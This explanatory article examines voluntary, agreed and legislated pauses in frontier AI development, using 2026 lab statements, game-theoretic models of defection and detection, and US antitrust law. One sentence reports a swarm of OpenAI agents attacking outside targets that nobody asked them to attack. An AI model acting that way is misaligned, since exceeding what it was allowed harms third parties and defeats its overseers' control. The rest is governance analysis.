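# Voluntary and legislated pauses in frontier AI development: how the source of a halt changes its effects

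## What a pause is and who can call one

A pause in frontier AI development is a temporary stop to a specified part of the work on the most capable AI models: training them, using them inside the company that built them, or releasing them to customers. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training its largest models for six months. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest US laboratories publicly supported slower development, and members of Congress introduced bills to require it. A halt that companies agree on among themselves can cover the same work for the same months as one imposed by statute, but the two differ in who can withdraw, who checks compliance, and who decides when the halt ends.

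A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In the United States, these companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a frontier model slightly more strictly, as one that is close to or above the average capability of the best existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Both definitions are relative, so the companies and models they cover change over time. A pause set at a fixed level of capability covers more models every year it lasts, while one defined by the frontier continues to cover only the leading models.

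Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advocates pacing and rejects a general pause. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to easing off the accelerator near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver should stop the car. In practice the distinction is less clear, because pacing can consist of short pauses. A company that waits some weeks before each training run pauses a defined activity each time, and the effect over the years is slower growth.

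A pause also needs a trigger, which is the event or test result that starts it, and a lifting condition, which is what someone must show, or what must happen, before the paused work may resume. The simplest lifting condition is a date. Alaga and Schuett prefer to use tests for both. Under their proposal, a pause starts when a model crosses a "danger threshold", and reaching a "safety threshold" ends it. They suggest setting the safety threshold higher, so that ending a pause takes a harder and more varied set of tests than starting one.

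### Training, internal use and release

The effects of a pause depend on which activity stops. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* lists three activities that Anthropic held back in late 2026. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller research projects continued. Separately, it limited internal use of one model during testing. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards. The training delay did not affect the models customers already had, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

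These acts reduce different risks. While training is paused, the more capable model does not exist, so nobody can steal or misuse it. If a developer limits internal use, the model exists but cannot speed up work on its successor. Postponing release keeps the model from the public and costs the company revenue, but staff may still use it to build the next one. A developer could therefore keep a strict pause on releases while its models' capabilities grew as fast as before.

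The sizes of the effects can also be counterintuitive. Along with the training delay, Anthropic adopted a standing rule that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the forecasting model of his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate the effects of both measures. In the model, the six-week training delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, pushed back the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

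That comparison is not quite even, because the delay happens once and the wait recurs with every model. The estimates are also very uncertain. But the direction makes sense, because research continues during a training delay, so the run may start later with better methods. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, because Amodei was measuring a company's place in the race, while Lifland was measuring the date at which dangerous systems arrive.

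### Four sources of a halt

In a unilateral pause, a developer decides to stop on its own, without a promise from anyone else. Anthropic's training delay is one example, and OpenAI has also paused its own training. The main advantage of a unilateral pause is that it needs no negotiation. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* accepts that one lab could pause immediately, but argues that this would accomplish much less than a joint stop because it would change who is in front without creating the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing.

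In an agreed pause, several developers promise one another to stop, with no law requiring it. The promise may be a public statement or a contract with penalties, and the parties choose the terms themselves.

A brokered pledge is a promise that a government asks for but cannot enforce as law. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is one example, though it covers safety practices rather than a halt. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments signed by six US companies.

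A legislated pause is one that a legislature requires and can enforce with penalties. Some developers say they would prefer the decision to be made this way. In a June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI wrote that choices about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes, not by any single lab, company or interest group.

Each of these pauses has outsiders, developers it does not bind because they did not sign or are beyond the law's reach. Only a party to the pause can defect, by continuing or resuming the paused work while the others keep to it. A unilateral pause has outsiders but no parties who could defect.

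### The scheme of coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal is still the most detailed plan for combining these pieces. Frontier models are tested for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and other developers are told of the failure and pause their work on similar models. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, with help from outside auditors where possible. Work resumes only when the safety threshold is met. Unlike a general moratorium, which stops everyone whether or not a test has found anything, the scheme repeats this process each time a model fails.

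During the pause, developers stop training and fine-tuning the failed model and models like it, stop deploying them, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw those copies, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to release frontier models that way at all.

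The five steps stay the same in all four versions of the scheme. What changes is who holds each power.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides that work may resume | Source of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Nobody in particular; results are public | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers only | Each developer for itself | Unilateral decisions |
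| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | Agreement |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Agreement |
| Required pausing | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator | Statute |

Voluntary pausing is a set of unilateral pauses, which public pressure may or may not synchronize. The pausing agreement is a purely agreed pause, and required pausing is a legislated one. The mutual auditor is harder to classify. It rests on private contracts, which makes it an agreed pause, but the developers have signed away the decision to resume, much as a statute would take it from them. The source of a halt therefore does not always determine who controls it. The scheme has no separate version for a brokered pledge. Because nobody could enforce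 such a pledge, it would be closest to voluntary pausing, with a government supplying some of the pressure.

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the most feasible version, but they like it least. They place the mutual auditor near the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. Eventually they want a legal requirement, because they expect it to achieve the highest compliance and because it is the only version in which a democratically legitimate body takes part in the decision. The drawbacks they list for the legal route are the time legislation takes, lobbying for weaker rules, and regulators who may have reasons not to enforce them.

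They acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect. Their scheme specifies who acts and in what order, but it depends on two definitions they leave open: how dangerous a test result must be to start a pause, and which other models count as "similar" enough to stop along with the one that failed.

### From the open letter to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not quickly arrange a voluntary pause, the letter said governments should impose a compulsory one. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained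 that the pause would apply only to training, not to all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, though many readers had taken it to be broader. No lab paused. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that the companies kept accelerating and made vast investments in infrastructure.

For three years, calls for a pause came mostly from outside the leading companies. Then on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It did so in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. By then, Anthropic's own model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic wrote that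 it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed to verify that others had stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The conditions are demanding. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic promised research towards such systems but did not claim that they existed. It stated only what it expected to do under conditions that had not yet been met, and did not promise to stop.

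In July employees of the frontier companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to stop. They wanted the option of gaining more time, and said that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

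On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for a change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development markedly since the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei argued that the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous ones (making them behave as people intend). Amodei thought the models of 2026 were strong enough for this, so an extra year or two would now be worth having.

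The essay sets out three steps, each addressed to somebody different:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access, a permanent place inside it. Anthropic committed itself to this unilaterally and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
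3. The United States and other democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of the three is a pause. Pacing means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the endorsements, which came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. These messages endorse an essay but include no date, threshold or cut in anyone's training. Altman gave the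 most concrete response, saying that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

At the end of November, Amodei was still arguing against a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Yet the legislation he outlines in the same essay includes something very like a pause. As Ortutay (2026) summarizes it in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, once a model's capabilities passed a set level, its developer could not train or deploy it unless safety and security had improved to match. Whatever its supporters call it,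 this rule has a trigger, a lifting condition and a government to enforce it, and closely resembles the fourth version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

No joint halt is in force in December 2026, either by agreement or by statute. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood at the labs in August to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that there were no formal agreements to pause or slow down. The September endorsements did not produce an agreement. Anthropic's training delay binds only Anthropic, and in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether anyone else would do the same. On 2 December the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were still asking for rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*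 (2026).

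## Why developers keep or break an agreed pause

An agreed pause that isn't backed by law lasts only while each developer expects to do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this condition holds.

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, have promised each other to stop training more capable models. In each period, say a month, each lab either pauses or races. A lab's payoff is C when both pause, D when only it races, N when both race, and S when only it pauses. The payoffs cover everything the lab's leaders care about, which may include the danger of a disaster as well as profit. The numbers below are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first.

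| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | 2, 18 |
| **A races** | 18, 2 | 6, 6 |

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 18 by racing and 10 by pausing. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 2 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 6 each instead of the 10 each they would get if both paused.

D might fall from 18 to 9 if the leaders of both labs came to think that racing could end in a disaster that would hurt them too. A would then prefer to pause if B pauses, since 10 is more than 9, but would still prefer to race if B races. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, in which the labs either both pause or both race. Neither lab gains by breaking a pause that the other keeps, but either may break it out of fear that the other is about to.

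*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a condition that determines how much trust the pause needs. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, A should pause when pC + (1 − p)S is greater than pD + (1 − p)N. In the assurance game above, p must exceed 80%. If A lost less by pausing alone, with S at 5 instead of 2, p would only have to exceed 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no level of trust is enough.

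Askell and colleagues derive from this condition five factors that favor cooperation: more trust, a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. They use "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable investment in safety while companies continue to compete in research. A full pause requires a developer to give up more, so the temptation to defect and the loss from complying alone are both probably larger than in the cases they had in mind.

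### Which game the laboratories are in

Axios described the labs' position in July 2026 as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because a lab that slows alone risks commercial and technological defeat. But that risk exists in both games, where the payoff for slowing alone (S) is 2. The games differ in whether a lab would race after its rivals had stopped.

An August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely misalignment must be before a side whose rival has stopped does better by stopping too. Suppose that everyone's payoff is zero if nobody builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone gains W if the system is aligned and loses X if it is misaligned, which has probability q. Building alone is then worthwhile only if q is below W / (W + X). This threshold is 10% if X is nine times W, and 1% if X is 99 times W. The harm from losing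 the race does not enter the formula, because the rival is assumed to have stopped. Above the threshold, the essay argues, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and the hard part is verification.

The calculation is sound, but it takes W and X as given. One commenter objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning enormously, which raises the threshold. Both labs must also put the risk above the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a lab that puts the risk at 20% would stop if its rival did, but a rival that puts it at 5% would keep going, and the first lab, knowing this, would keep going too. Such differences are likely. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should carry on.

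Others have also argued that AI developers face an assurance game. The LessWrong essay credits Katja Grace with making the point for years. Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, have argued that states face a "trust dilemma" of the same kind. The labs' own leaders have sometimes talked this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Anthropic's conditional offer in June has the same form. These statements are only weak evidence of an assurance game, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to stop and loses nothing by promising to join them.

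*Racing to Ruin* models two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from further scaling, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, but if the risk is high, it stops if and only if its rival stops. Companies that would at first ignore a rival's pause could therefore come to match it as their models become more dangerous.

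Whether a state pauses also depends on how much it fears catastrophe and whether it is ahead or behind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, each pauses regardless of the other. At a lower level of fear they face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, and lower still, both race. In another case, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, which is roughly where Amodei places the leading US companies. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but they find limited room for a stable one at present.

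### Repetition and the delay before detection

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, labs may keep a pause if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each lab pauses as long as the other does, and races permanently once it discovers a breach. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let d be the weight a lab gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's, and let k be the number of periods before the other lab detects a breach.

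A lab that keeps the pause gets C in every period. A defector gets D for k periods and N in every period after that. Averaged over time with the weights d, the defector's payoff comes to (1 − dᵏ)D + dᵏN. Keeping the pause is at least as good when C is no smaller than this, which rearranges to:

dᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

With C = 10, D = 18 and N = 6, the right-hand side is 8/12, or 0.67. If detection takes one period, d must be at least 0.67. If it takes three periods, d must be at least 0.87, because the defector receives the high payoff for longer and is punished later.

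Ordinary commercial impatience would rarely break such a pause. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a monthly d of about 0.99, and with these payoffs it would keep the pause even if detection took four years. But d must also account for the chance that the race ends before the punishment arrives. If the race has a one-in-five chance of ending each period, d can be no higher than 0.8, and the pause holds when detection takes one period but fails when it takes two.

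In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a 0.2 probability of ending each round. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran a version with language models as the companies and extended it to more than two companies. In that version, the unsafe choice has the higher payoff in every single round, and its only drawback is a growing risk that the company loses everything it has earned. The stakes in such games are tiny compared with those of a real lab, but the finding about falling behind suggests watching the lab in last place during a pause, because a pause freezes the ranking and that lab gains the least from keeping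 to it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the formal model closest to the present situation. Two firms each choose a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those two. Whenever the leading firm's models are ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit, so any concern for the public would make restraint easier than the model predicts.

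Whether developers keep an agreed pause depends on how the risk of racing compares with what a firm gains by racing. A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's capability grows. The risk is expressed as an effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that represents the rising danger over the course of the race.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot sustain permanent joint pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
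- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium and pacing still is.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate what a leader earns if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety moving at half the top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are possible at a hazard of 0.9. At that hazard, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. Slowing down reduces its earnings by less than 2%, but a profit-maximizing firm would still refuse to do it. Both firms would be better off if the rival slowed down too.

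If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, a grim trigger can sustain pacing in this middle range whenever permanent pacing is worth at least as much as permanent racing, because a firm that defects gains nothing from surprise. The simple formula gives the same condition, C ≥ N, when k = 0.

Firms can use an AI system internally for months before releasing it, so they do not see each other's progress at once. When the model includes this lag, firms facing moderate risk can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. If the lag is L, a firm that secretly defects gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead when both race afterwards. Evaluators embedded in each company could shorten the lag. Transparency cannot sustain pacing when risk is below the lower cutoff, and firms can sustain pacing at any lag when risk is at or above the upper cutoff.

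The result for actual pauses is less encouraging. If both firms are level and slightly ahead of safety, they stop until safety catches up. If they are far ahead, they keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to danger throughout. This follows from the assumption that existing models remain dangerous during a pause. *Racing to Ruin* assumes instead that only further development creates risk, so stopping removes it immediately. The first assumption seems closer to the truth for stolen or misused models, and the second for a disaster caused by a new, stronger model.

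Faster detection can also make a pause less likely. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop under any circumstances. A firm can then stop on an agreed date, or keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster detection shortens the wait for confirmation, so firms that would have stopped together may each decide to wait. In their numerical example, a firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop at all. The joint stop fails if the average detection time falls below about 2.3 units of time, and stopping first becomes worthwhile for a firm only below about 0.6. Between those values, both firms race until disaster.

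### When a lead cannot be undone

The threat to resume racing deters defection only if racing would leave the defector worse off than the pause did. Suppose a defector's head start lets it earn P instead of N in each period after detection. The condition for keeping the pause becomes dᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P). If P is 9, d must be at least 0.89 even when detection takes a single period. If P is 10, dᵏ must be at least 1, so no lab that discounts the future at all will keep the pause.

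A lead can make it worthwhile to break a pause if the defector, once caught, does as well as it would have done by complying, even if the lead falls short of world domination. Recursive self-improvement could produce such a lead quickly, if a few months of secret research gave a lab systems that then did the next stage of research faster than its rivals could. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that repeated dealings normally make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, but that very rapid progress would turn the race back into something close to a game played once.

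*Cooperating against Catastrophe* optimistically assumes that every firm has the same top speed, so a defector's lead stops growing once its rival starts to race. If a lead in capability also made research faster, the gap would keep widening after detection, and the longest detection delay a pause could survive would be shorter than the model implies.

Whether developers keep a pause depends as much on how valuable they believe winning would be as on its actual value. Roussel and colleagues find that a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China have accelerated despite acknowledging that the technology could fail catastrophically, when investors facing extreme uncertainty usually wait. Tan explains this as a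 preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first. A lab that believes second place is worthless will give less weight to any punishment that comes after the race is over.

### What more members do

At least five US companies work at or near the frontier, so considering only two labs is a simplification. Adding more companies changes the calculation in several ways.

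Adding more labs can make a pause harder to sustain, even if each lab trusts the others just as much. In the assurance game above, a lab needed to be more than 80% sure that the pause would hold. Suppose it gives each other lab an independent 90% chance of complying, and that one defector is enough to spoil the pause. With one other lab, 90% is sufficient. With four others, the chance that all of them comply is only 66%, so the lab does better by racing.

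Each member's share of the benefit from a pause also shrinks as more labs join. If five labs share the totals that two shared before, each gets 4 when all pause and 2.4 when all race, while a lone defector still gets 18. With detection after one period, d must now be at least 0.90 instead of 0.67, and with detection after three periods it must be at least 0.96. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a lone defector gains as much from four rivals as from one, which if anything understates that gain.

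In the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), adding teams also usually makes disaster more likely. Each team draws a capability level at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. Another parameter, enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's victory, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

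If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of µ divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk to zero. Adding teams raises the risk except when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

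Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk rises when all the teams know one another's capabilities. With two teams in the same example, it rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its safety margin. In later models, visibility generally supports restraint. The results differ because each team in the 2013 race chooses only once, so nobody can respond to a breach. Knowing whether a rival has kept its promise makes retaliation possible, whereas knowing how strong it is encourages racing, so a pause would benefit from checks that confirm compliance without revealing how capable each lab's models are.

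In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They found that spreading the same resources over more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Mergers and devices that let firms commit themselves help in some of the cases they examined.

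A large pause is still possible. Fudenberg and Koh note that their result extends to any number of firms if observation is perfect and immediate. Once the risk is high enough, the first firm to stop knows that the others will see it, each of them knows the same about its own decision to stop, and the last firm left prefers to stop too. Pauses among larger groups break down because firms learn late, or can't be sure, whether others have stopped, and because each member gets a smaller share from keeping its word.

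### Reputation, retaliation and fines

A statute changes the payoffs by adding an expected penalty for defecting, which equals the fine F times the probability that the authorities catch the lab. To deter a lab whose rival is pausing, the expected penalty must exceed D − C, which is 8 in the original table. The fine must therefore exceed 16 if the chance of detection is one in two, or 80 if it is one in ten. These figures cover one period of defection, so a lab that could race for three periods before the authorities checked would need a fine about three times as large.

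Under grim-trigger retaliation, both labs pausing is one stable outcome and both racing is another, so the pause depends on what each lab expects of the other. An expected fine above 8 removes this dependence by making pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. If B races, for example, A gets 2 by pausing and less than −2 by racing. The pause also no longer depends on how much each lab values future payoffs. If the expected fine is between 4 and 8, each lab prefers to pause when the other races and to race when the other pauses, so one lab may still defect.

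Unlike a fine on the defector, retaliation also hurts the complying lab. When A punishes B by racing, A's own payoff falls from 10 to 6, and if the pause was meant to prevent a disaster, racing brings that disaster closer. After a breach, the injured lab may therefore prefer to forgive and negotiate, and a lab that expects this has less to fear from defecting.

Reputation works like a fine with no set amount. A lab that breaks its word may lose customers, staff and the goodwill of governments, and it will comply if it expects that loss to exceed 8. But the loss may not be that large. Askell and colleagues observe that buyers can seldom judge how safe an AI system is, and that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Customers are even less likely to notice a secret training run, and it may give them a better product. Reputation also deters labs least when a pause is already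 failing, because a lab that breaks the pause after others have can blame them. It probably matters more with employees, who know what their company is training and can leave.

Agreements and penalties can support each other. Suppose the labs write a contract under which a defector expects to pay 4 for each period of undetected racing, half the amount needed to deter defection by fines alone. The payoff from defecting, D, falls from 18 to 14. The threshold for keeping the pause then drops from 0.67 to 0.50 when detection takes one period, and from 0.87 to 0.79 when it takes three.

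Older industries offer some evidence for combining self-regulation with government enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes of self-regulation in the United States, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, and one possible reason is that a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions. The comparison can't prove that enforcement made the difference, because the two industries differ in many other ways, but the result is what we would expect from the payoffs.

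A decisive lead weakens fines as well as retaliation. No company can pay more than it owns, and a court can collect only from a company it still has power over. If the prize for defecting is large enough, D − C exceeds any fine that a government could credibly impose. Askell and colleagues therefore expect measures taken in advance, such as industry rules or international oversight, to be more effective than liability after the fact if progress is very rapid. In the table, such measures remove the option to race, while a fine only lowers its payoff.

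## What the law allows: agreements between rivals and statutory orders

A contract with penalties would make an agreed pause more stable, but the contract may be illegal under US antitrust law. Courts do not enforce promises that would violate that law if kept. A developer that broke an unlawful agreement to pause could therefore refuse to pay the penalty, while developers that kept to it could be sued for doing so. A statute ordering the same halt would remove this problem, though it would face constitutional challenges.

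### Why a pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, as illegal "per se". Once the plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court will not hear evidence that it served a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms.

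An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce, develop or sell. A joint pause takes this form because rivals promise not to develop or release the better models that competition would have produced. A court applying the per se rule would not consider whether their motive was to prevent a disaster or to raise prices.

The US government has previously treated an agreement to slow research as an antitrust matter. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them. The companies settled without a trial, so no court decided which rule applied.

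In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a college sports association's limits on how many football games its members could televise. The Court wrote that it ordinarily condemns output limits per se. It applied the rule of reason instead, because college sport cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules, but it still struck the limits down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts may also hold back from the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. Developers could make both arguments for a safety pause, but an AI company, unlike a football team, does not need its rivals in order to offer its product.

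Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is beneficial, so a court could not consider the argument that it was too dangerous for one industry. The argument for a joint pause, that competition pushes developers to move faster than is safe, is very similar.

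Developers would do better to argue that coordination improves competition. For example, if customers cannot judge how safe a model is, shared tests might let companies compete on safety. That argument justifies shared tests more easily than a halt. Felstead sees some room for a court to treat frontier AI more charitably, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction.

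A sympathetic administration could not remove the antitrust risk, because state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. At the federal level, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share civil enforcement, and only the department can prosecute crimes. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Given these potential damages and the years a ruling could take, a company's lawyers may advise against a pause that a court would eventually have allowed.

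### How the risk varies with the kind of pause

Felstead assesses each version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme and finds that the risk depends on how far developers commit themselves to one another.

- Voluntary pausing carries little risk. A developer that stops on its own has made no agreement, even if public pressure leads several to stop at once. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege more than parallel behavior.
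- The mutual auditor carries an intermediate risk. Separate contracts and objective tests help the argument for the rule of reason, but one company's failed test still halts another company's product.
- A pausing agreement carries the highest risk, because developers promise one another to curtail research and supply. A court might condemn it per se.
- Required pausing carries no antitrust risk, as long as developers do only what the law requires.

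The line between separate decisions and an agreement is less clear than this ranking suggests. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients and asked for the same restrictions. The Supreme Court held that distributors who knew the plan called for joint action, and took part in it, had conspired, even without proof that they had spoken to one another. A public essay inviting rivals to slow down, followed by their public assent, shares some of these features.

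The invitation may carry a risk even if nobody accepts it. The FTC has used its separate power over "unfair methods of competition" against companies that invited rivals to collude and got no answer. In one case, it acted against the marketing company Valassis over remarks on a call with investors.

An older promise in OpenAI's charter could go beyond unilateral action and involve an agreement between rivals. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before it does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", which would meet Section 1's requirement that there be an agreement.

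The commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection that make a joint pause work would also make it easier to prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire". Lawyers could reduce the legal exposure by making the promises vaguer and the checks weaker, but each developer would then have more reason to doubt that the others were complying.

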